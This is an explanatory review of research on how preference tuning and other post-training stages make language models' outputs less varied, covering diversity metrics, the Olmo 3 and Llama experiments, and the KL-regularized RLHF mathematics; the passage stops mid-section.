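# Similar outputs from preference-tuned language models: evidence of undisclosed AI use, and a cost to culture

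## What does it mean for AI outputs to be alike, and how is it measured?

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of a set of texts. The term has become common in research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models tend to give the same few answers to questions that have many good ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The largest group of answers compared time to a river.

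Similarity between AI outputs matters for two reasons. A teacher who receives near-identical essays from students who never spoke to each other might infer that they used the same chatbot. And if much of a society's writing passes through a few AI systems with the same tendencies, its range of ideas and styles may narrow. Both concerns depend on what "alike" means, and researchers have used the word in several ways.

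### How a model draws a text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The same question can get a different answer each time. How different depends on how widely the model spreads its probability.

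Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before each draw. The model first computes a raw score uᵢ for every token i, and at temperature t the probability of that token becomes

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

Suppose that after the words "Time is a" a model gives "river" a probability of 0.8, and "thief" and "weaver" 0.1 each, at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "river" rises to 0.97. At temperature 2, it falls to 0.59. The order of the candidates never changes, so "river" stays the most likely word however high the temperature is.

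Top-p sampling instead cuts off the unlikely tokens. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after examining what GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote under other rules. Searching for the most probable text made the model repeat the same phrase. Sampling from the full distribution produced nonsense, because tens of thousands of tokens were each improbable but together came up often. This second problem limits how much variety a higher temperature can usefully add, since raising the temperature makes those same tokens more likely.

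### What each stage of training adds

The probabilities come from training, which runs in stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and intermediate versions along with the finished models. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a body of text. For Olmo 3, this text was up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and similar material. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and one on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

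Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the assistant's role by example: the model trains on requests paired with good answers. People can write those answers, but so can other models. The SFT data for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 contains about 2.3 million worked answers from just two "teacher" models, according to Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

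Preference tuning uses comparisons in which a person or a judging model picks the better of two answers to the same request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), according to *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), developers collect these judgements, train a separate "reward model" to predict them, and then repeatedly adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the leading method in a class that trains directly on the preference data, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

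Olmo 3's last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer is right. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that another language model, Mellum2, was trained this way instead of with RLHF because every available training prompt allowed such a check, and a learned reward model would only have added noise. A program can check a sum or a piece of code, but it is much less useful for judging which of two poems is better, so taste enters training most directly through preference tuning.

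These later stages are short. For the larger Olmo 3 model, they took about nine days, compared with 47 for everything before them. They still change the spread of answers a great deal, though Karouzos and colleagues found that the stage causing most of the change differs between versions of the model.

### Whose texts are alike

The simplest case is one model giving similar answers when asked the same question many times. Similarity across models is different. Suppose three companies' models each have a favourite metaphor for time, one a river, one a thief and one a weaver. Each model would repeat itself almost perfectly, yet a person who consulted all three would get three ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* using a scheme from ecology. They measure variety inside each model, among the models' average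 answers, and in the whole pool of answers.

Cross-user similarity is the similarity between texts that different people submit. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) lists it as homogenization in human-AI collaboration, alongside the within-model and between-model kinds. The model affects it less directly, because people bring their own notes, reject drafts and rewrite sentences, which can dilute any sameness in the model's outputs. People also write alike without AI when they have read the same textbook or answered the same narrow question. The teacher therefore needs a measurement of what users hand in, and a measurement of the model's repetitiveness cannot replace it.

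### Measuring words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. N-gram diversity, in the definition that Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, give, is

number of distinct n-grams / total number of n-grams

Lexical diversity is the variety of words and phrases in a set of texts. One way to measure it is to divide the number of distinct words by the total number of words. For example, the sentences "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" contain eight words, five of them distinct, so their single-word diversity is 0.63.

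They have a well-known defect, which is that longer texts repeat more words. Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, add up the ratio for n from 1 to 4, so that the maximum is 4. News articles averaging 452 words scored 2.64, while reference summaries of the same articles, averaging 52 words, scored 3.16. People wrote both. Some researchers therefore correct for length. Karouzos and colleagues divide the number of distinct n-grams, U, by the number one would expect from T random draws out of a vocabulary of size V:

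U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1) / V)ᵀ))

### Measuring meaning

Semantic diversity, the variety of ideas, needs a different tool. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two texts with vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

and equals 1 when the directions coincide. For a set of K texts, researchers usually report the mean over all pairs:

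mean similarity = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σᵢ﹤ⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the mean pairwise distance.

An average of this sort is hard to read as an amount. If a set holds two equally common and wholly unrelated answers, the mean distance is about 0.5; with four it is 0.75, with eight 0.875. Each doubling of variety moves the figure less. Ecologists met the same problem when counting species and settled on the effective number. Take the share pᵢ of each answer, compute the entropy H, and exponentiate:

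H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ  effective number = exp(H)

With shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230, or about 0.64, and exp(0.64) is about 1.9. The set contains three different answers but has only as much variety as 1.9 equally common ones. Reports should always give the shares alongside this figure, because two answers at roughly half each would also produce a figure near 2.

Someone must sort the answers into categories before calculating the effective number, and how they sort them can determine the result. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 750 answers giving metaphors for time, the effective number of comparisons was 6.2. Many of those answers offered several metaphors, and among the 617 that gave only one, the effective number was 1.9.

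The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, avoids the sorting. It starts from a table K of the similarities between all n texts, takes the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n (numbers that describe how many independent directions the table contains, and how much weight each has), and puts them through the same formula:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

A set of identical texts scores 1, and a set of n wholly dissimilar texts scores n. The table below compares the measures on ten answers, of which eight are the identical river line, one uses a thief metaphor and one uses a weaver metaphor. The middle column assumes that different metaphors have a similarity of 0, and the last column assumes 0.7, which is closer to what embedding models give in practice.

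| Measure | Different metaphors at 0 | Different metaphors at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine similarity | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Effective number | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Vendi score | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The ten answers are the same in both columns. Only the embedding model's idea of distance has changed.

There are many more such measures, and their names are inconsistent. "Remote-clique" means the sum of all pairwise distances in one paper and their mean in another. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of them on sets that varied in one property at a time: how many categories the set contained, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how far apart the categories were. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three. This is a concern because much of the homogenization literature relies on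 it. However, the natural texts in the test came from different Wikipedia topics, which are much further apart than fifty answers to one prompt.

### When words and meanings disagree

N-gram diversity measures variation in wording, so it can miss similarity in ideas. It rates "Time is a river" and "Our hours flow like water" as perfectly varied, at 1.0, because they share no words, though they express much the same idea. "Time is a river" and "Time is a thief" express different ideas but score 0.63 because they share most of their words.

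This also happens on a large scale. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 stories per prompt from Olmo 3 before and after its later training. Lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning model, while semantic diversity, the mean pairwise distance, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model's stories were more alike in content but more varied in wording. Part of the rise in lexical diversity may be an artefact, because the team sampled every model at temperature 0.6, below the 1.0 recommended for the base model, and low temperatures encourage repeated phrases. The low temperature does not explain the fall in semantic diversity as easily.

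Readers' judgements agree more closely with the semantic measures than with the vocabulary measures. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked people whether pairs of answers differed in a way a user would find meaningful. Embedding distance correlated at roughly 0.8 with their judgements, and vocabulary measures at roughly 0.65. Language models did better still, at 0.90 to 0.94, when they were told what kind of difference counts for the task. The study was small, with 22 annotators and 105 pairs of answers, all written by one model.

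### Similar compared with what?

Two answers can have a high cosine similarity largely because they address the same question. Any two sensible replies to one prompt share a topic, a rough length and a good deal of vocabulary, whoever wrote them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues found that a single model's answers to one open question usually had an average similarity above 0.8. For reference, they gave the similarity of randomly paired answers, between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs mostly answer different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues put the median at about 0.11 for unrelated prompts, and at 0.70 to 0.72 for answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Sharing a prompt therefore accounts for most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.8. A revised caption in *Artificial Hivemind* now describes the random pairs as a guide to the scale and not a matched baseline,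 though how much convergence remains is still in dispute.

A human baseline, the similarity of texts that people write unaided for the same prompt, would settle whether models' outputs are more alike than people's. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and many people might well use it too. Neither team collected a usable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but left it out because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

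Model outputs can be compared with human texts where these are available, but the result can depend on the measure. Shaib and colleagues compared news summaries by models and journalists, after cutting every summary to the length of the shortest. The models' summaries were less varied than the journalists' when measured by compression (repetitive text shrinks more when zipped) and by word overlap, but an embedding-based score barely differed between the two groups.

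### When sameness is a fault

A model should give the same answer to 17 × 23 every time, but other requests leave room for variety. Jain and colleagues sort requests into eight categories by the kind of variety a user would want. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" should get one answer, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" can be answered with different countries. "How many divisors does 196 have?" has one answer but several ways to reach it. A request for a riddle leaves nearly everything open. Methods that encourage variety on every request produce wrong answers when only one answer is right. On such questions, higher temperatures and generic requests for diverse responses produced about two different answers per question in five tries, at least one of which had to be wrong.

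Many requests fall into several categories at once. In Dhingra's example, a person asking how to manage severe chronic pain needs the same safe dosages every time but also a wide range of treatments to consider. Similarly, two students' essays on why Isaac Newton is famous should agree about gravity and the laws of motion. If the essays also share an opening image, an unusual order of points and a closing turn of phrase, the assignment alone explains the similarity much less well.

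## Does preference tuning make a model's answers less varied?

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an early case against preference tuning by a researcher who writes as janus, compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied that there is no one answer, often with a probability above 99% on each token. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it gave 97 far more probability than any other number, while davinci spread its probability fairly evenly. Janus used the term mode collapse for this concentration of probability on one or a few answers when many would do, and blamed RLHF. However, text-davinci-002 turned out not to have been trained with RLHF.

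Janus later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and put a correction at the top of the post. OpenAI had used the same human feedback data to fine-tune the model on answers that raters had scored highly. When others asked text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, the random-number question, the fixation on 97 was gone. The post's better evidence against reward training was an anecdote about an OpenAI model that engineers had pushed too hard towards positive sentiment. Every text it wrote ended at a wedding party, whatever the prompt.

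Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained a base model from Meta to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on human-written summaries and then by RLHF. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF summaries were better than the SFT ones, but those of any one post were much more alike, both in wording and in embedding distance. RLHF summaries of different posts were also more alike, though by a smaller margin, which suggests that the model applied a house style whatever the input.

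Some of their other results were less consistent. A third measure, which counts how often one output implies or contradicts another, showed no meaningful difference between the two versions. The first tests on general instructions also showed no meaningful difference, though Kirk and colleagues suspected that longer answers had distorted the measurements. RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, and raising that penalty lowered variety further, although one would expect it to preserve variety. The study also left out the base model, so it could not show how much variety SFT had already removed.

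Later work therefore measured each training stage separately. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) distinguished variety in next-token probabilities from variety in whole outputs. They found supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reward-based training affected the two differently.

### One family of models, stage by stage

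Karouzos and colleagues give the fullest account so far in their study of Olmo 3. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, ranging from school mathematics and programming to news summaries, stories and contested moral questions. Each version answered every prompt 16 times. The team scored the answers on lexical diversity, semantic diversity, the Vendi score and the implication-and-contradiction measure.

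Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models both go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, but on different data. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. Six other models, called RL-Zero, are trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. The table shows how much semantic diversity changes at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

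| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Preference tuning hardly changed the variety of answers on the Think line, but on the Instruct line it removed more than a third of the variety that SFT had left. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT data, which came from two teacher models for Think and from a wider mix for Instruct. A model trained to imitate two teachers already gives similar answers, so DPO has little variety left to remove.

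The Instruct line's SFT, however, started from the Think model after that model's own SFT, not from the base model, and 62 points of variety had already been lost by then. The second round of SFT, on broader data, restored 24 points, and DPO then removed 23. This makes the case against preference tuning look stronger, since DPO reversed nearly all of the gain. But nobody has seen what the broader data would have done to the base model on its own.

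The RL-Zero models show that reinforcement learning does not have to make a model's answers less varied, but they are weak evidence of this for open-ended writing. Their rewards covered skills such as mathematics, code and following instructions. Their stories stayed varied, but the training had barely touched story writing, since a judging model rated their stories no better than the base model's. The models also solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for the finished Think model.

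The team also tested whether written-out reasoning made the Think models' answers less varied, by having the models skip it. They report that variety did not recover on any task, but their per-task figures are less clear-cut. On summaries of Reddit posts, semantic diversity doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 without the reasoning, close to the base model's 0.35, and it roughly doubled on two sets of news articles. Summary quality dropped steeply on at least one of those sets, so part of the recovered variety may be bad summaries.

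### More words, fewer ideas

The measures can move in opposite directions. The wording of the Olmo 3 stories became more varied, while their content became more alike. Most of each change happened during SFT (about 88% in the Think model).

A trained assistant can use a large vocabulary to write 16 versions of one plot, while a base model may repeat its phrases in stories about subjects as different as a shipwreck and a divorce. The Vendi score, which expresses variety as an equivalent number of wholly different stories, was 6.9 for the base model's 16 stories and about 2.6 for those of the finished models.

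The increase in lexical diversity appears mainly in long, open-ended answers, such as stories and replies to contested questions. On one-sentence news summaries, lexical diversity fell from 0.67 in the base model to 0.59 in the finished Think model, and semantic diversity fell from 0.45 to 0.09.

### Was the lost variety worth having?

A model that makes more mistakes will usually give more varied answers, because there are more possible wrong answers than right ones. The base version of Olmo 3 solved 56% of the school mathematics problems on the first attempt. Training that removes the errors lowers measured variety by removing answers that no user would want.

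Karouzos and colleagues separated real narrowing from the removal of errors on six tasks where a program can check the answer. They computed semantic diversity once over all 16 answers and once over only the correct ones. If training lowers the first figure by 0.30 and the second by 0.15, half of the loss counts as real narrowing and the other half came from removing errors. Real narrowing accounted for 83% of the loss on instructions with checkable requirements, between 57% and 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another. None of the six tasks was open-ended writing, where no program can identify the errors.

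Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for the quality objection in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They argue that variety is useful only among outputs that are good enough to use. In their main test, each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 descriptions, which specified a program's input but left its purpose open. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they returned identical results. Over the whole batch, preference-tuned models scored higher for this "effective" diversity than SFT or base models because they wrote so many more valid programs.

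Preference-tuned models also came out ahead on 100 story prompts, but the scoring deserves a closer look. A judging model rated each story's quality and the similarity of each pair on scales from 0 to 1, and the score for a pair was

quality of first × quality of second × (1 − similarity)

In an invented example, a base model's stories have a quality of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.2, so a pair scores 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.13. A preference-tuned model's stories have a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.7, so a pair scores 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.24. The preference-tuned model gets almost twice the diversity score, although its stories are far more alike, because the formula counts quality twice. When Shypula and colleagues left quality out of the score, the preference-tuned models' stories were clearly less varied than those of the SFT and base models.

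When they repeated the code comparison on valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models. Which result matters depends on how the model is used. Someone who generates 32 ideas and keeps the workable ones is better off with the preference-tuned model. A teacher who compares essays sees only what students thought good enough to hand in, because students have already discarded the garbled outputs. What matters to the teacher is variety among good outputs, which preference tuning reduced, at least on code.

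### Requests with no errors to remove

The quality objection does not apply to random numbers, because every number in the range is as good as any other. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked models for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, with four further-trained versions. Three came from stages of Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, and the fourth was Meta's own assistant. The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly, while the trained versions strongly favoured 7 and were about ten times as far from an even spread, or more. Of the four trained versions, the one from the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage was closest to even.

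A game of hide-and-seek shows more clearly how much each training stage reduced variety. The model picked a hiding place each round, and its opponent, which knew the model's probabilities, searched the most likely spot. The score was the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost, and a perfectly random hider would score about 71. Both SFT and preference tuning made the model much easier to find. Among the larger models, which have 70 billion parameters, the base version scored 51, the SFT version 6 and the DPO version −30. The fully trained version, which added reinforcement learning, scored −34.

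West and Potts also held small poetry contests on four topics, with people comparing the poems in pairs. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but won on overall preference only once. Readers' preferences correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). The evidence is thin, with only five poems per model on each topic, but it hints that training on such preferences teaches a model to be pleasant more than original.

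*Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) compares models with a human baseline, which most of this research lacks. In earlier experiments, people had picked the colour they most associated with words such as "chalk" or "obligation" from 88 options. Each person answered twice for every word, so the researchers could distinguish variation in one person's answers from disagreement between people. They used ten open models to simulate populations of individuals, and none reached the human level of disagreement. Versions trained on human or AI preferences were usually at least as uniform as their counterparts without that training. Google's Gemma models were an exception when the researchers varied the temperature.

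In a second task, about which animals or politicians resemble each other, a few models without preference tuning matched people, but most did not. Preference tuning therefore cannot explain the whole gap between models and people.

### Preferences that a base model already has

The number 7 was already the base model's most frequent answer, though only by a little, so later training may have exaggerated an existing tendency. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that this happens generally. In their view, pretraining creates a model's favourite answers, and training it as an assistant makes them more pronounced.

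They first measured how similar answers were after each stage. Each model answered each of the 100 open questions from *Artificial Hivemind* 50 times. The figures are mean cosine similarities.

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

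Fortier and colleagues conclude that answers have already converged strongly before preference tuning begins. Also, nearly the same questions drew the most uniform answers after SFT and at the end of training. The table supports their conclusion better for Olmo than for Tülu. The Tülu scores after SFT are close to the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. If that level holds for these questions too, the Tülu models had barely converged after SFT, and DPO caused most of the convergence.

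To find out what SFT can teach, Fortier and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on about 950 ordinary examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors had the same form as "time is a river" but covered none of the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The trained model still favoured certain comparisons, with the most common one for each topic making up 39% of its answers on average.

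Fortier and colleagues next added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison's average share rose to 69%. When it used an implausible comparison, such as time as a sandwich, the model never repeated it, and "river" remained the usual answer for time. They infer that SFT can amplify convergence but cannot introduce it.

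The inference goes further than the experiment supports, because the lack of any trace from a single odd example is weak evidence of how a teacher's habits affect a student model. In a follow-up, the model adopted the sandwich metaphor when five to seven copies appeared among roughly a thousand examples. Ordinary SFT data are full of repetition, and a phrase that both teachers of the Olmo 3 Think models overuse could appear in thousands of examples.

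Their third experiment showed that a few words in an assistant's voice can give a base model an assistant's lack of variety, without any training. Given the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the Llama base model compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. With the same addition, the base version of Olmo 3 chose a thief in 85% of its metaphors, and the base version of Qwen3, a Chinese open model, did so in 76%.

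That is good evidence that the favourites exist before SFT, but it does not show that they come from human writing, because text collected from the web in recent years includes chatbots' answers. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 converged with so little prompting because its pretraining contained more assistant-like material. Later training also has some influence over which of several favourites becomes the most common. For nostalgia, the Llama base model's most frequent comparison was a time machine, at 30% of its answers, but after SFT it was a photograph.

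The study covers one kind of request and five topics, and its training experiments used one small model. It did not trace the favourites back to the pretraining text, apart from a first check which found that frequency alone did not predict them.

### How much is due to preference tuning itself?

Preference tuning makes answers less varied, but in recent open models SFT has usually reduced variety more. DPO accounts for about 6% of the net loss of semantic diversity in the Olmo 3 Think line and 35% in the Instruct line. In the hide-and-seek game, it accounts for about 43% of the drop in the larger model's score. These percentages measure different quantities, so an average would mean little, but all are below half. The Tülu similarity scores are the best evidence that preference tuning accounts for a larger share.

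The amount of variety that preference tuning can remove seems to depend on how much is left after SFT. This may also explain why Kirk and colleagues got different results for their two models. Their summarising model was trained on summaries by many different people, and RLHF then made its summaries much less varied. Their instruction-following model was trained on answers from a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and RLHF made no meaningful difference to its variety. Kirk and colleagues attributed this to the length of the answers, but a model trained on another model's answers may have had little variety left to lose.

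These shares probably understate the influence of human preferences, because some of the Instruct line's SFT examples came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. A model trained on their answers can pick up the effects of preference tuning during SFT, even though that stage uses no preference data. To separate the effects of the two stages, researchers would need to fine-tune a base model only on varied human writing, then preference-tune it, and measure variety before and after each step. Kirk and colleagues came closest with their Reddit summaries, but they did not measure the base model.

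## Why would learning from human preferences narrow what a model says?

Preference tuning can narrow what a model says even if the raters are careful, the reward model is accurate and the training works perfectly. The usual training objective has an exact mathematical solution, and with the settings developers commonly choose, that solution puts nearly all the probability on a few answers.

### The goal and its solution

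In RLHF, a model should earn a high reward without drifting far from the model it started as. This starting point is the reference model, normally the SFT version. Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives a whole answer y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

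KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

Putting the second formula into the first and collecting terms gives

J(π) = −β × Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)))

The values π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) need not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, produces a proper distribution, π*, and the goal becomes

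J(π) = −β × KL(π ‖ π*) + β ln Z

Z does not depend on π, so J is highest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. The best possible model is therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by exp(reward/β). For two answers a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to compare time to a river or a thief, the river comparison earns 0.2 more reward, and β is 0.05. The odds of choosing the river rise by a factor of exp(0.2/0.05) = exp(4), or about 55, so its share rises from 50% to 98%.

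A reward gap of 0.2 is small. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry rule, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))). With a gap of 0.2, that chance is 55%. Training on the preferences of nearly indifferent raters can thus produce a model that almost always gives the same answer.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, express the same result in terms of raters' votes. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, the optimal model under either RLHF or DPO gives that answer with probability proportional to π_ref × p^(1/β). They say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1, so p is raised to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the optimal model gives the preferred of two answers when the reference model is equally likely to give either.

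| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Sharpening of this kind is sometimes useful. In one preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time. Much of that disagreement may be random error, and following the majority removes such errors. But if 45% of readers really prefer the thief, following the majority removes an answer that many people wanted.

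### Equal rewards preserve the imbalance

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out that when raters like several answers equally, the optimal model keeps only as much variety among them as the reference model had. With equal rewards, the exponential equals 1, so the ratio between two answers doesn't change. If the reference model chooses the river 98 times for every 2 times it chooses the thief, so does the optimal model, whatever the value of β.

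At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward answer by more than 10⁴³. They conclude that common settings make the training target narrow from the start, so better data, more computing power or a better training algorithm would only bring the model closer to that target.

Between these extremes, β decides whether a common answer beats a better but rarer one. In one of their simulations, the common answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05, and the rarer one had a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. The two tie when

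β = (1 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.13

The common answer wins when β is above that value, and the rarer one wins when β is below it. The simulated model switched answers at a β between 0.10 and 0.15, as the formula predicts. A developer could balance these two answers by choosing β exactly, but balancing a third answer would generally require a different value.

Some researchers attribute the narrowing to the direction of the KL divergence, which changes if the two models swap places in the formula. The usual direction is commonly thought to settle on one peak of a distribution, and the reverse to cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues show that swapping the models gives a different optimum that can be just as narrow. The swap also leaves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers unchanged.

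They then tested the usual method on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model. They asked it for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally if the format was right. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run ended with the model giving only one of the numbers. In most runs it was 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

The formula does not fully explain this result. With equal rewards, a model that starts with a moderate preference for 1 should keep that preference moderate, and no run should settle on 2. Unless the model hardly ever said 2 at the start, something in the training process pushed it past the optimum.

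Training can also stop well short of the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, which was already an assistant, on ordinary chat requests with a learned reward model. With GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, semantic diversity fell only from 0.22 to 0.19. The number of distinct kinds of answer in ten tries barely changed, from 4.01 to 3.96, and variety of wording increased. The formula describes the optimum that training moves toward, so a developer who stops early may see little of the narrowing it predicts.

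### Does the KL penalty cause the problem or limit it?

In an earlier paper, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) used the same formula to defend the penalty. They start with the case where there is no penalty. A model that maximises reward alone should put all its probability on the single best answer, or on several if they tie exactly, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

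With the penalty, the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence. The reference model is the prior belief, exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and the tuned model is the revised belief. Korbak and colleagues argue that this is why RLHF can keep a model's fluency and diversity. The theoretical paper *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) supports their argument. It finds that diversity keeps falling without the penalty, and that the penalty preserves some of the base model's diversity but lowers training accuracy.

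Korbak and colleagues use the same mathematics as GX-Chen and colleagues, but they compare the penalised optimum with total collapse, so it looks diverse. It looks narrow to GX-Chen and colleagues because they compare it with a model that gives every good answer a high probability.

The Bayesian reading also shows that a small β counts the same evidence many times. At β = 0.05, the evidence for an answer is p²⁰, the probability that 20 independent raters would all choose it. A single 55–45 split therefore counts as if 20 people in a row had agreed. Bayes' rule is a sound way to combine a prior with evidence, but it does not correct for this repeated counting.

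Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty itself, because one setting, β, controls both how strongly it rewards the model for spreading its probability and how strongly it rewards the model for staying close to the reference model. A developer who lowers β to allow new behaviour also weakens the reward for variety. This is a fair criticism of the design, but it does not mean that removing the penalty would help.

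None of these accounts easily explains why variety fell further when Kirk and colleagues raised the penalty, since a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to the SFT version.

### Popular answers get more practice

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, place the cause in the average reward itself. Their argument concerns the path of training, which could explain why models overshoot. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on its own answers, so it gets more practice at the answers it already gives often. For answers i and j with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, they derive

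rate of change of ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

where aᵢ, the advantage, is the reward of answer i minus the current average reward.

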